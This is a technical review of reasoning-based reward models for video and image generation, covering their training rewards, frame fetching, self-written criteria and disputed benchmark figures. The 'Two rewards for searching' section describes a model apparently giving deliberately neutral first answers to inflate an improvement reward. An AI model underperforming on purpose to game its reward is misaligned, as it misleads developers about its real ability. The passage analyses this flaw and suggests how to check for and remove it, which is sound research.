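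Experiments with text reward models offer some independent support. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained several 4B reward models on the same data. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of difficult reasoning questions, accuracy was 64.0% for written scores, 65.8% for a scoring layer without a reasoning trace, and 71.9% for a scoring layer that read the trace. On RM-Bench, the layer that read the trace was only 0.4 points ahead of written scores. Each result comes from a single run.

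LatentRM also fills the gap in DeScore's reward by rewarding each trace according to the probability the scoring layer gives to the human ranking, given that trace. The model therefore learns to write traces that help the layer match human rankings. This improved accuracy by a further 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 points on PPE Correctness. LatentRM hasn't been shown to work for images or video.

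### The case for written verdicts

A model that writes its verdict needs no extra layer or second loss, and it runs on ordinary language-model software. Because the judgment is in the text, a program can check whether it agrees with the trace. This is harder with DeScore, whose score can be high even when the trace is critical. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage because a poor trace needn't ruin the score, but it also makes the trace a less reliable explanation. A developer can estimate how much the trace matters by scoring the same videos with and without it. The comparison is fair because random masking prepared the layer for both cases.

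Direct comparison is most useful when two items are close in quality, because a model, like a human annotator, may be able to rank them even when it would give both the same score.

Verdicts are easy to combine by majority vote. If each trace is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a vote over five traces is right 84% of the time. In practice the traces share many errors, so the gain is smaller. Voting can also lower accuracy on pairs that the model tends to misjudge. If five independent traces are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. The traces should include both orders of the pair, or any position bias will carry over into the vote. DeScore can similarly average its scores over several traces, so voting favors verdicts only over scoring layers that don't read a trace.

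## Letting the model fetch more frames or write its own criteria

A reward model can't reliably judge a pair of videos if the frames it sees leave out the moment that decides the comparison. VR-Thinker starts with four frames from each video. About 16% of the videos in VideoGen-RewardBench have roughly 173 frames, so four evenly spaced frames are about 43 frames apart. If a dog holds a frisbee for 20 frames of such a video, there is a 53% chance that none of the four shows it. In a 49-frame video, the gap is about 12 frames, so at least one of the four would show it.

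### How VR-Thinker looks for more evidence

Wang and colleagues let the model ask for the frames it hasn't seen. For each pair, the process is a loop:

1. The prompt contains the eight starting frames, the total number of frames and a note that the eight are evenly spaced.
2. The model writes a summary of anything in the frames that could matter for the verdict, and then reasons about it.
3. If it is ready to decide, it gives its final judgments on the three dimensions and overall. Otherwise it gives provisional ones, with a confidence level from 1 (high) to 3 (low).
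4. After a provisional answer, it lists the numbers of the frames it wants. A program adds them to the input, and the model returns to step 2.

The starting frames and all the text stay in the input, but the program drops fetched frames after a set number of rounds, by default one. At 500 tokens per frame and eight frames per request, the visual input stays at about 8,000 tokens however long the search lasts. Keeping every frame would raise it to 24,000 after five requests. But once a frame is dropped, the model loses any detail it left out of its summary unless it fetches the frame again.

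### Two rewards for searching

Reinforcement learning could easily teach the model to stop requesting frames, because many pairs are easy enough to judge from the starting frames and a badly formed request lowers the model's reward. Wang and colleagues therefore add two terms to VR-Thinker's format and accuracy rewards.

One pays for improvement between successive answers:

r_gain = k × Σ (accuracy of answer i + 1 − accuracy of answer i)

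The answers in the middle cancel out, which leaves k × (accuracy of the last answer − accuracy of the first). With the published setting, k = 0.2, the frisbee videos would give these rewards:

| First answer | Last answer | Accuracy reward | Gain reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four judgments right | All four right | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Tie" on everything | All four right | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
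| All four wrong | All four right | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| All four right | Video 1 on everything | 0.67 | −0.07 | 0.60 |

For any k above zero, a model that can answer correctly straight away earns more if its first answer is neutral, and more still if it is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that raising k above 0.2 didn't help, and they suggest that the model was probably staying neutral on purpose, though they don't report seeing this in the traces. It would be easy to check for, because the accuracy of first answers would fall during training while the accuracy of last answers held steady. A developer could remove the incentive by measuring the starting accuracy in a separate run on the eight initial frames, so that a response can't lower its own baseline.

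The other term is an exploration bonus for responses that fetch frames:

bonus = 0.5 × max(0.2 − share of responses that fetched frames, 0)

With eight responses per pair, the bonus applies only when exactly one of them fetches frames. The share is then 12.5%, and that response gets 0.0375. If two fetch frames, the share is 25% and the bonus disappears. Wang and colleagues avoided a flat bonus because it would have kept rewarding pointless requests. But if the model stops fetching frames entirely, their bonus can't restore the behavior because there is no response to reward, so the method relies on the supervised stages to establish frame fetching first.

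Removing either term lowered accuracy, and removing the gain reward did more damage.

### Does the search help?

To test whether the model's choice of frames matters, Wang and colleagues answered its requests with random frames from the same videos. Accuracy fell clearly, although they show this only as a chart. Part of the drop may have occurred because the model was never trained on mismatched frames, such as receiving frame 70 after asking for frame 28.

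The results on long videos are more informative. This table gives VR-Thinker's lead over UnifiedReward-Think, in percentage points, on each full benchmark and on the tenth of it with the longest videos:

| Benchmark | All pairs, no ties | Longest tenth, no ties | All pairs, with ties | Longest tenth, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 1.9 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
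| MJ-Bench-Video | 3.7 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

The lead grows in every comparison, as we would expect if the older model is missing frames, but it hardly grows on GenAI-Bench when ties are included. I give the most weight to VideoGen-RewardBench.

The benchmark has more than 26,500 pairs, so its longest tenth is large enough to keep the standard error below one point. The longest tenth of MJ-Bench-Video has only about 100 pairs, which gives a standard error of about four points.

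The lead grows much less on the 10% of examples with the longest prompts, where it is 2.1 points on GenAI-Bench and 2.5 on VideoGen-RewardBench, excluding ties. This suggests that the larger lead on long videos comes from the extra frames, and not just from a general advantage on hard cases.

An alternative to letting the model fetch frames is to put more in the prompt from the start. Going from eight frames to 32 raised UnifiedReward-Think's accuracy by 0.6 or 0.7 points on all three benchmarks. With 256 frames, its accuracy was lower than with eight on GenAI-Bench (79.8% against 80.4%) and VideoGen-RewardBench (78.7% against 79.1%), but higher on MJ-Bench-Video (73.1% against 71.9%). UnifiedReward, which doesn't reason, showed a similar pattern. VR-Thinker beat every version of both models, but its lead over the 32-frame UnifiedReward-Think was only 1.3 points on GenAI-Bench and 0.7 on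 VideoGen-RewardBench.

VR-Thinker also runs faster and uses less cache memory than the 32-frame model. On one A800 GPU, it took 7.6 seconds per judgment and used 7.1 GB, compared with 10.3 seconds and 16.1 GB. The eight-frame model took 5.4 seconds and used 4.1 GB.

These results don't fully isolate the effect of fetching frames, because the two models were trained on different data. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a version of VR-Thinker trained on the same pairs without the ability to fetch frames.

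### Searching for something that isn't there

VR-Thinker sometimes requests more frames when the answer is already clear. In one published trace, the prompt asks for a girl walking forward. Video 1 shows her and video 2 shows an empty street. The model correctly prefers video 1 but gives its lowest confidence level, reasoning that the girl might appear in frames it hasn't seen. It then requests frames 24, 28, 32, 36, 84, 88, 92 and 96. By the numbering in the trace, the model started with every twelfth frame, so it already had four of these eight.

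The same thing happens when two videos are nearly identical and the model searches for a hidden difference. Wang and colleagues report that the extra rounds rarely change the verdict but do add delay. They expect little trouble in practice because ordinary preference data contains few such pairs. But near-identical pairs are likely in generator training, where the model compares several videos that one generator made from the same prompt. VR-Thinker's reward does not penalize extra requests. Wang and colleagues propose adding a small set of training examples that teach the model to stop, and a small penalty per request might also work.

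### Judging a long video in pieces

Another way to catch brief events is to look closely at every part of the video. *WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for world models that generate video in response to camera commands such as "forward" or "turn left". It splits each pair of videos into chunks of four commands. For each chunk, the reward model receives the source image, a grid of frames from the start, middle and end of each command, and four panels that compare the first and last frames of each command. The model picks which video follows the commands better and which has better visual quality. A vote over the chunks then decides each question for the whole video.

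On a benchmark of 760 pairs, the model agreed with people more often than GPT-5.5 did, by 3.4 points on following commands, 1.5 on appearance and 3.6 on motion. The benchmark has separate labels for appearance and motion, but the model gives a single verdict on visual quality.

This method doesn't rely on the model to choose where to look, but it requires information about when each action should happen, which camera commands provide and ordinary text prompts don't. The vote also ignores how much better one video is in each chunk, so video 1 still wins if it is slightly better in three chunks and much worse in the other two.

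### Criteria written for each prompt

More frames don't help if the model judges them by the wrong criteria. VR-Thinker always judges prompt alignment, visual quality and motion, but the criteria that matter most can vary with the prompt. For a classroom poster with four lines of text, spelling and placement may matter most, while a fight scene depends on whether the blows seem to land.

Three projects from 2026 have the model write criteria to suit the prompt. In February, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, introduced UnifiedReward-Flex. RubricRM followed in August and RewardVerse in September. They leave different amounts to the model:

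| | UnifiedReward-Flex | RubricRM | RewardVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Three dimensions | The 0–4 scale | The dimension to judge |
| Written by the model | Finer criteria, and extra dimensions if needed | Dimensions, weights and what each score means | Five criteria with weights and tips |
| Sees the images or videos while writing criteria | Yes | Yes | No |
| How it learns to write criteria | Imitation, then preference training | Imitation | GRPO |

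For an image of a child healing a wounded kirin, a mythical animal, UnifiedReward-Flex kept its three standard dimensions and added "Narrative & Interaction". The model picks a winner on each dimension, then an overall winner.

RubricRM bases its criteria on the prompt's requirements. For an edit that turns a photograph of a toy plane into a classroom poster, it gave 40% of the weight to the accuracy and placement of the text, 30% to style and 30% to preserving the plane. Both candidate posters had the right text, but one also had stray labels reading "Black" on the plane, and it scored 3.1 to the other's 4.0.

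Choosing weights is a judgment too, because the weights can change which image wins. Suppose that image A of the bicycle scores 4 for matching the prompt and 1 for visual quality, and image B scores 2 and 4. If matching the prompt has a weight of 65% and visual quality 35%, A wins by 2.95 to 2.70. If the weights are 55% and 45%, B wins by 2.90 to 2.65.

Kan and colleagues measured how stable RubricRM's choices are by sampling five sets of criteria for each prompt. The weights of matching dimensions differed by about 0.10 on average, the same size as the change in the bicycle example. For image generation, the similarity between dimensions was 0.76 within one prompt, 0.60 between prompts of the same type and 0.56 between prompts of different types. The criteria therefore adapt mostly to the individual prompt and little to its type.

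### Learning to write them

UnifiedReward-Flex starts from a version of UnifiedReward-Think and imitates 90,000 GPT-5.2 traces, half about images and half about videos. It then goes through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses instead of GRPO's groups. Wang and colleagues sample two traces for each remaining pair of images or videos. If only one reaches the human verdict, it becomes the preferred trace. If both do, GPT-5.2 picks the one with better reasoning and people verify the choice. If neither does, they discard the pair. The loss is:

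loss = −log σ(β × (change for the preferred trace − change for the other trace))

Here "change" means how much the log-probability of a trace has risen since DPO began, and β is 0.1. The formula is the same Bradley-Terry loss, with these changes in place of scores.

The ablation gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | GenAI-Bench images | MMRB2 images | GenAI-Bench videos | MJ-Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
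| UnifiedReward-Think | 72.3 | 66.0 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| Flex, imitation only | 71.5 | 67.5 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| Flex, DPO without pairs of two correct traces | 72.0 | 68.4 | 80.6 | 70.3 |
| Full Flex | 73.4 | 69.2 | 82.5 | 72.0 |

After imitation alone, the model with flexible criteria did worse than the one with fixed criteria on three of the four tests. The advantage appeared only with DPO, and on three tests more of it came from ranking two correct traces than from ranking a correct trace above an incorrect one. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for rewarding good reasoning as well as good verdicts, but it may also reflect the larger amount of training data. If each trace is independently right 72% of the time, both are right in 52% of pairs and exactly one is right in 40%, so adding the pairs with two correct traces more than doubles the data. They also didn't give UnifiedReward-Think,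 the fixed-criteria model, the same DPO training, so we can't tell from the table how much flexible criteria contributed.

RubricRM learns to write criteria only by imitating rubrics and scores that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote with access to the human label. Kan and colleagues discarded any whose weighted total favoured the wrong image. During GRPO, RubricRM is given Gemini's criteria and writes only the scores, because the reward compares scores dimension by dimension, which only works if the dimensions match. In use, RubricRM has to score with criteria it writes itself, and GRPO never trained it to write better ones.

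Imitation accounts for most of the gain. On MMRB2 images, the 9B model rose from 66.9% to 70.3% with imitation, then to 72.0% with GRPO. The comparison lacks a version that imitates equally detailed traces with the same fixed dimensions for every prompt, so the benefit could come from scoring several dimensions carefully, whether or not they suit the prompt.

RewardVerse is the only one of the three that uses GRPO to train the writing of criteria. The same model plays two roles, a writer and a scorer. Tang and colleagues first have Gemini 3.1 Pro draft criteria for each dimension from 30 pairs with human scores, revising a draft for up to five rounds when its scores are too far from the human ones. The scorer trains with these seed criteria. Then the writer produces eight new sets of criteria for each pair, and each set earns:

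r = σ(score of the preferred video − score of the other) + 0.5 × format + 0.5 × similarity to the seed themes

The first term is RewardVerse's graded reward for the score gap, but the similarity term can cancel most of its effect. For example, a set of criteria that separates the videos by 1.5 points and has a similarity of 0.4 earns 1.02 before the format reward, while a set that separates them by only 0.2 points but has a similarity of 0.9 earns 1.00. The reward therefore does little to move the model that writes the criteria far from Gemini's themes.

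The scorer gets no reward from this formula. At this stage it learns only from the loss that compares its gaps with human ones.

Tang and colleagues measured correlation with human ratings, averaged over 16 dimensions:

| Version | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full RewardVerse | 0.530 | 0.416 |
| No tips under each criterion | 0.497 | 0.398 |
| Seed criteria only, writer not trained | 0.456 | 0.364 |
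| No separate training of the scorer first | 0.431 | 0.355 |
| No criteria, trained on the same 480 pairs | 0.439 | 0.351 |
| No criteria, no training | 0.361 | 0.234 |

The full version, with criteria written for the prompt, reached a correlation of 0.530, against 0.456 with fixed criteria. This is the most direct evidence that prompt-specific criteria are better, but the full version also trained for a second stage, in which the scorer kept learning, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. A second stage with the seed criteria would have separated the two effects. Writing its own criteria did little for the untrained model, whose averages over the same 16 dimensions come to about 0.34 for Pearson correlation and 0.25 for rank correlation, close to the results with no criteria.

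### Criteria without human labels

Human labels cover either a fixed list of dimensions or only the overall preference. Nobody labelled the kirin images for "Narrative & Interaction", so human labels can be used to check UnifiedReward-Flex's final verdict but not what it writes under that heading. A model that chooses its own criteria can also more easily justify a verdict it has already reached, because if it leans towards image A, it can pick dimensions on which A does well.

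One of UnifiedReward-Flex's published traces shows how much of the scoring is left to the model. The prompt asks for a woman pouring water from a kettle while the camera stays still. Video 1 has realistic water but a moving camera, while video 2 keeps the camera still but has water that looks like gel. Under prompt alignment, the model splits ten points between the videos on each of four criteria, for a total of 23 for video 1 and 17 for video 2. Someone who cared about the explicit instruction to keep the camera still could reasonably have chosen video 2 on that dimension.

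The three projects limit the problem in different ways. UnifiedReward-Flex has people verify GPT-5.2's choices between correct traces, which checks the reasoning as a whole but not each criterion. RewardVerse only uses dimensions that people have rated, so each set of five criteria has a matching human label, though the individual criteria don't. Its criteria writer also never sees the videos, so it can't tailor the criteria to favour one of them.

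Kan and colleagues answer the objection most directly. They argue that a person chose the winner and Gemini only explains the choice, so its biases can affect the dimensions but not the label. When they compared rubrics from three teacher models, the rubrics shared at least one dimension in 91.5% of comparisons, and at least half of the shorter rubric's dimensions in 62%. They regard the remaining differences as legitimate, because different criteria can support the same preference. Sharing one dimension is weak evidence of agreement, though, because visual quality is the most common kind in Gemini's rubrics for generated images. Their argument also supports the label more than the dimension scores, which Gemini wrote to fit the label. Kan and colleagues warn against treating the rubrics as objective standards or as guaranteed explanations of a decision.

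A small set of human labels for invented criteria wouldn't be hard to collect. A developer could take a few hundred criteria from finished traces, show annotators the two outputs with one criterion at a time, and ask which output is better on that criterion and whether the criterion matters for the prompt.

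## Measuring accuracy and what reasoning adds

Published accuracies for the same reward model on the same test can differ by more than 20 points, so readers need to know what each test contains and how each team calculates accuracy.

### What the tests contain

Most of the published results come from five tests. In the first three, the model compares generated videos, and in the other two, it compares written answers to questions about images.

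| Test | Pairs | Contents | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench (video part) | 1,891 | Clips of 2 to 2.5 seconds, mostly from older generators | Overall preference |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 26,457 | Clips of 4 to 6 seconds from 12 newer generators | Overall and three dimensions |
| MJ-Bench-Video (test part) | 1,085 | Videos, each pair with its own prompt | Overall and five categories |
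| VLRewardBench | 1,250 | General questions, hallucination, reasoning | Better answer |
| Multimodal RewardBench | About 5,000 | Correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and questions about images | Better answer |

A reward model that judges older videos well can fail on newer ones. Liu and colleagues found that VideoScore, a scoring model from 2024, had 71.7% accuracy on the older videos in GenAI-Bench but only 50.2% on the newer videos in VideoGen-RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%.

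VideoGen-RewardBench is also less precise than its size suggests. It has only 420 prompts, with about 12 videos each, and its 63 pairs per prompt include nearly all of the 66 that 12 videos can form. One misjudged video can therefore produce up to 11 wrong verdicts. The usual formula treats those errors as independent, so the standard error it gives, 0.3 points, is too small.

The benchmark from MM-RLHF is much smaller. The percentages that Zhang and colleagues publish for its five categories are consistent with a total of 170 pairs, which means overall accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points.

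### Accuracy with and without ties

Suppose people judged 30 pairs of videos and called 10 of them ties. Model A never answers "tie" and picks the right winner in 16 of the other 20. Model B answers "tie" on 6 of the 10 tied pairs, but also on 4 of the 20 pairs with a winner. It gets 14 of the remaining 16 pairs right.

| Way of counting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| With ties, all 30 pairs | 16/30 = 53% | 20/30 = 67% |
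| Without ties, a "tie" answer is an error | 16/20 = 80% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Without ties, "tie" answers left out | 16/20 = 80% | 14/16 = 88% |

Model B does better on two of the three measures and worse on the third. Papers usually report the first measure and one of the other two, often without specifying which.

The example has about the same share of ties as GenAI-Bench's video pairs, judging by the score that Liu and colleagues report for random guessing. A model that never answers "tie" can score at most about 67% on those GenAI-Bench pairs. On VideoGen-RewardBench, where about one pair in six is an overall tie, the limit is about 83%.

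This is why Wang and colleagues, who trained UnifiedReward-Think without tied pairs, don't report its accuracy with ties when it writes a trace. They do report it for direct answers, where leaving out tied pairs lowered accuracy with ties. On GenAI-Bench videos, that accuracy fell from the starting model's 60.7% to 57.8%, while accuracy without ties rose from 77.2% to 81.6%.

Scoring models have an advantage when accuracy includes ties, because researchers choose the tie threshold that works best on the test labels. They can't adjust a model's written "tie" this way. Accuracy without ties is therefore the fairer way to compare the two designs, provided the paper explains how it treats "tie" answers.

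### What reasoning adds

UnifiedReward-Think is almost as accurate when it answers directly as when it writes a trace first, so it offers an unusually direct test of where the gain comes from. Wang and colleagues also ran GRPO on the starting model with verdicts only. These are percentages without ties, except that the last column is the average over VLRewardBench's three categories:

| Model | GenAI-Bench videos | GenAI-Bench images | VideoGen-RewardBench | VLRewardBench |
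|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.2 | 70.9 | 79.3 | 66.6 |
| GRPO without traces | 78.4 | 71.3 | 79.5 | 67.4 |
| Full training, direct answer | 81.6 | 71.9 | 79.9 | 71.3 |
| Full training, with trace | 82.3 | 72.5 | 80.5 | 72.3 |

On GenAI-Bench videos, full training raised accuracy by 5.1 points, and 4.4 of those remain when the model answers without writing a reasoning trace. VLRewardBench shows a similar pattern. On VideoGen-RewardBench, the total gain is only 1.2 points, half of which comes from writing the trace. Most of the large gains therefore come from training, while writing the trace adds 0.6 to 1.0 points on each of the four benchmarks. Differences that small are close to the noise on any one benchmark, though all four are positive.

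The reasoning trace takes a lot of compute for what it adds. Wang and colleagues, who built VR-Thinker, timed UnifiedReward-Think at 5.4 seconds per judgment on one GPU, and its starting model, UnifiedReward, at 0.93 seconds without a long trace. For a million judgments, that is about 1,500 GPU hours compared with 260. A developer who skipped the trace could use some of the saved time to judge each pair in both orders.

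It is harder to say whether training on reasoning traces produced the gains. The verdict-only model went straight to GRPO, while the full model first went through two supervised stages with about 100,000 further pairs available. Verdict-only GRPO may also have had little to learn from, since a confident model that writes only a few words will often give the same answer in all eight samples, leaving no difference in reward between them. To isolate the effect of the traces, the comparison would also need a model fine-tuned on the same pairs with only the labels, then trained with GRPO.

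To compare designs for R1-Reward, Zhang and colleagues trained four versions of the same 7B model on the same 200,000 pairs. On VLRewardBench, a plain scoring layer reached 56.4%, a scoring layer that reads a critique 60.8%, supervised training on traces 64.8%, and reinforcement learning 71.9%. The two scoring models rate each answer separately, while the other two compare both answers directly, and Zhang and colleagues credit direct comparison for most of the supervised version's advantage. The 7.1-point gain over supervised training is therefore better evidence for reinforcement learning than its larger lead over the scoring models, but it doesn't measure how much the trace helps at test time.

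In both projects, scores on hallucination questions improved most during reinforcement learning. These questions also account for most of the gain from UnifiedReward-Think's full training. Its score rose by 14.6 points on hallucination questions, 1.6 on general questions, and only 0.9 on the category called "reasoning". When the model answered directly, the hallucination gain was still 12.4 points. R1-Reward reaches only 63.8% on general questions, compared with 84.7% for IXC-2.5-Reward, a scoring model trained on over a million examples.

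Later results are mixed. Reasoning traces helped DeScore and LatentRM but made VideoScore2 worse at choosing between videos. Wang and colleagues measured a rise from 58.8% to 61.5% for DeScore on held-out pairs from its developers' own dataset, a much smaller gain than on VideoGen-RewardBench. All three studies compared separately trained models rather than switching off the trace in a trained reasoning model, so UnifiedReward-Think's result still needs independent replication.

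Reasoning also accounts for only part of the lead over older models. On VideoGen-RewardBench, UnifiedReward-Think scores 6.6 points higher than VideoReward, the 2B scoring model that Liu and colleagues trained, but UnifiedReward was already 5.4 points ahead before it was trained to reason at length.

### One model, three results

Three teams have run the same models on the same two video tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent, excluding ties. The DeScore paper calls VideoReward "VideoAlign".

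| Model | Test | UnifiedReward-Think's developers | VR-Thinker's developers | DeScore's developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think | GenAI-Bench | 82.3 | 80.4 | 70.9 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | VideoGen-RewardBench | 80.5 | 79.1 | 58.2 |
| UnifiedReward | GenAI-Bench | 77.2 | 76.8 | 68.6 |
| UnifiedReward | VideoGen-RewardBench | 79.3 | 78.6 | 56.4 |
| VideoReward | GenAI-Bench | 73.3 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
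| VideoReward | VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.9 | 73.8 | 72.2 |

The first two teams' results nearly agree. Wang and colleagues gave UnifiedReward-Think eight frames, and the 0.7 points it gained with 32 would close half of the gap between 79.1% and 80.5%. Even a small gap matters here because VR-Thinker scores 82.3% on GenAI-Bench and 80.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench, exactly the figures that UnifiedReward-Think's developers report for their own model. VR-Thinker therefore leads on these two tests only against the rerun. The rerun is still the better comparison because one team ran both models, but a lead of one or two points depends on how well that team set up its rival's model.

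The DeScore paper's appendix partly explains its figures. Wang and colleagues scored models on VideoGen-RewardBench using its text-alignment labels, whereas the other two teams used the overall labels. VideoReward has a separate text-alignment score, so its accuracy fell little. UnifiedReward-Think gave an overall verdict, which Wang and colleagues compared with a label for alignment alone.

VisionReward shows roughly how much accuracy drops when alignment labels replace overall labels. Liu and colleagues measured it at 67.6% on the overall labels and 61.2% on the alignment labels, close to the 61.1% in DeScore's table. If UnifiedReward-Think lost as many points, it would fall from 79.1% to about 73%. If it lost the same share of its advantage over guessing, it would fall to about 68%. The published figure is 58.2%, so at least ten points remain unexplained.

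On GenAI-Bench, UnifiedReward-Think scores 9.5 points lower than in VR-Thinker's rerun. The change of labels can't explain this gap, because GenAI-Bench has only overall labels.

For UnifiedReward, a likely cause is that it scored each video separately. According to the appendix, the evaluation used the alignment score that UnifiedReward wrote for each video, and two videos often get the same score. A version of UnifiedReward also scored about five points lower in *GenArena* when it rated videos separately.

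UnifiedReward-Think is different because the appendix describes it as a model that compares pairs. The gap between the two teams' results for it may come from how they treated "tie" answers. The DeScore paper reports 54.8% for it on GenAI-Bench with ties, but a model that never answered "tie" would have scored only about 47%, so it must have answered "tie" on some pairs. If it did so on 12% of the pairs with a winner and got 80.6% of the others right, its accuracy would be 70.9% with the ties counted as errors and 80.6% with them left out. That difference almost exactly matches the gap between the two teams' results. This explanation fits the numbers, but it is a guess. The appendix explains how to compare two scores but not how to treat a written tie, and it doesn't specify which version of the model was tested.

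Until someone reruns the evaluation, 58.2% is a poor estimate of UnifiedReward-Think's accuracy, and DeScore's 18.6-point lead is not good evidence for separating the score from the reasoning trace. The text also calls 58.2% the best result for a generative model, but the table lists VisionReward as generative, with 61.1%.

VideoReward's results are stable because it outputs one number per video, which leaves evaluators few choices to make when comparing two videos. With a reasoning model, the result can also depend on the prompt, the order of the videos, the sampling temperature and the program that extracts the verdict. A paper that reruns another model should first check that it can reproduce that model's published accuracy, and should publish all of these details along with the individual verdicts.

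### Totals that don't fit their parts

UnifiedReward-Think's overall accuracy figures on VLRewardBench are inconsistent with its category scores. Overall accuracy should be an average of the three categories, weighted by the number of questions in each. After rejection sampling, accuracy was 6.8 points above the starting model on hallucination questions and 4.6 points above it overall. GRPO then raised hallucination accuracy by another 7.8 points and accuracy in both other categories slightly, but overall accuracy rose by only 1.7 points. No fixed set of weights can produce both overall gains.

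The results for general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro do fit one set of weights: about 14% general questions, 59% hallucination and 27% reasoning. Applying these to the published category scores changes the ranking:

| Model | Published overall | Recalculated overall | Average of the three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.5 | 62.6 | 66.6 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 73.8 | 71.6 | 72.3 |
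| R1-Reward | 71.9 | 76.9 | 71.4 |

UnifiedReward-Think is ahead by 1.9 points in the published overall figures, while R1-Reward is ahead by about five in the recalculated ones. The papers don't explain the mismatch, and the error could be in the category scores rather than the totals. The simple average at least agrees with the categories in both papers, so it is the safer figure to quote. By that average, GRPO added 3.0 points to UnifiedReward-Think, and rejection sampling added 3.3.

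### Voting over several traces

To test majority voting, Zhang and colleagues sampled 15 responses per pair from R1-Reward at temperature 1 and compared the vote with a single response in which the model always picks the most probable token:

| Test | One response | Vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| VLRewardBench, overall | 71.9% | 76.5% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 82.2% | 83.3% |
| MM-RLHF benchmark | 80.6% | 86.5% |

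On VLRewardBench, accuracy rose most on reasoning questions, from 64.8% to 73.7%. On Multimodal RewardBench, coding rose from 79.6% to 85.8%, while mathematics fell from 83.1% to 81.3%. The gain on the MM-RLHF benchmark amounts to only ten more correct pairs out of 170. Most of the benefit comes from the first five responses, which already reach 85.3% on that benchmark. Adding ten more triples the number of responses but adds little accuracy.

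A single R1-Reward response is right 71.9% of the time, and a majority vote over 15 responses is right on 76.5% of pairs. If the responses' errors were independent, the vote would be right on over 96% of pairs, so the lower figure confirms that the responses share many errors.

Zhang and colleagues also count how often at least one of the 15 responses is right. This measure is useful in mathematics, where a model is unlikely to guess the right answer, but here there are only two possible answers. Fifteen coin flips include the right one 99.997% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁵), and a model that picks the right answer to a question only 30% of the time will do so at least once in 15 tries 99.5% of the time. R1-Reward's rate approaches 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has the potential to classify every pair correctly, but the result shows only that it seldom gives the wrong verdict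 all 15 times.

### Accuracy on each dimension

VR-Thinker writes a judgment on each dimension, and two of its test sets have human labels for those dimensions. But the paper calculates accuracy only from the overall verdict, so there is no published figure for how often the model is right about motion. Scoring the separate judgments would have taken almost no extra work, since they were already in the output. UnifiedReward-Think also uses only the overall labels on VideoGen-RewardBench, and DeScore uses only the text-alignment labels.

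The best published breakdown is for a model that doesn't reason. Liu and colleagues report VideoReward's accuracy on every label in VideoGen-RewardBench. The last column calculates how much of the distance between random scores and perfect accuracy the model covers:

| Label | Without ties | With ties | Random scores, with ties | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 75.7% | 59.7% | 47.4% | 23% |
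| Motion quality | 74.7% | 66.0% | 59.1% | 17% |
| Text alignment | 72.2% | 53.8% | 37.3% | 26% |
| Overall | 73.6% | 61.3% | 41.9% | 33% |

Because most motion labels are ties, motion is the dimension on which VideoReward improves least over random scores, even though its accuracy with ties included is highest there. Developers who report accuracy by dimension should therefore include the random baseline for each one.

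Without these figures for reasoning models, we can't tell whether rewarding each dimension makes the dimension judgments more accurate or whether the model mostly repeats its overall preference for each dimension. This matters more than another point of overall accuracy to a developer who wants to improve a generator's motion specifically.

### How high accuracy can go

People disagree about which video is better, so no model will match every label. In describing how VideoGen-RewardBench was annotated, Liu and colleagues don't report how often the three annotators agreed. The 89% agreement reported for *VisionReward* is for yes-or-no questions about a single image or video, which are probably easier than choosing between two.

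We can roughly estimate the limit with a simple calculation, ignoring ties. Each annotator is assumed to have an independent probability a of choosing the option most people would prefer, and the label is the majority vote of three annotators.

| a | Two annotators agree | The label is the majority preference | A fourth annotator matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 90% | 74% |
| 85% | 75% | 94% | 81% |
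| 90% | 82% | 97% | 88% |

The third column is a perfect model's expected score, which is the ceiling. If a is 85%, the best published results of 80% to 82% match those of one more human annotator but are at least 12 points below the ceiling. If a is 80%, the models already do better than one person. These figures are rough because real disagreements are concentrated on close pairs, and a reviewer settles them instead of a majority vote. Publishing the three original votes for each pair would allow the figures to be measured instead of estimated.

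R1-Reward's results on Multimodal RewardBench fit the idea that the highest achievable accuracy is lower on matters of opinion than on matters of fact. Its accuracy is 99.6% on safety and 86.5% on questions about images, but 74.0% on general preference, its lowest category.

### Current standings

The table shows the best results, in per cent, from the projects covered so far. The three video columns exclude ties, and MMRB2 stands for Multimodal RewardBench 2.

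| Model | GenAI-Bench videos | VideoGen-RewardBench | MJ-Bench-Video | MMRB2, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think (2025) | 82.3 | 80.5 | 70.9–71.9 | 66.0 |
| VR-Thinker (2025) | 82.3 | 80.5 | 75.6 | – |
| McSc (2025) | 82.7 | – | – | – |
| UnifiedReward-Flex (2026) | 82.5 | – | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| DeScore (2026) | 76.5 | 76.8 (alignment labels) | – | – |
| RubricRM, 9B (2026) | – | – | – | 72.0 |

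Later teams measured UnifiedReward-Think's scores in the last two columns. VR-Thinker had an advantage in reaching 75.6% because it trained on other pairs from MJ-Bench-Video, but leaving those pairs out of training lowered the score by only half a point.

On GenAI-Bench videos, four models score within 0.4 points of each other, and the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the benchmark can no longer rank them. It also contains short, low-resolution clips that look little like what current generators produce, so a new result there is less informative than one on VideoGen-RewardBench or MMRB2.

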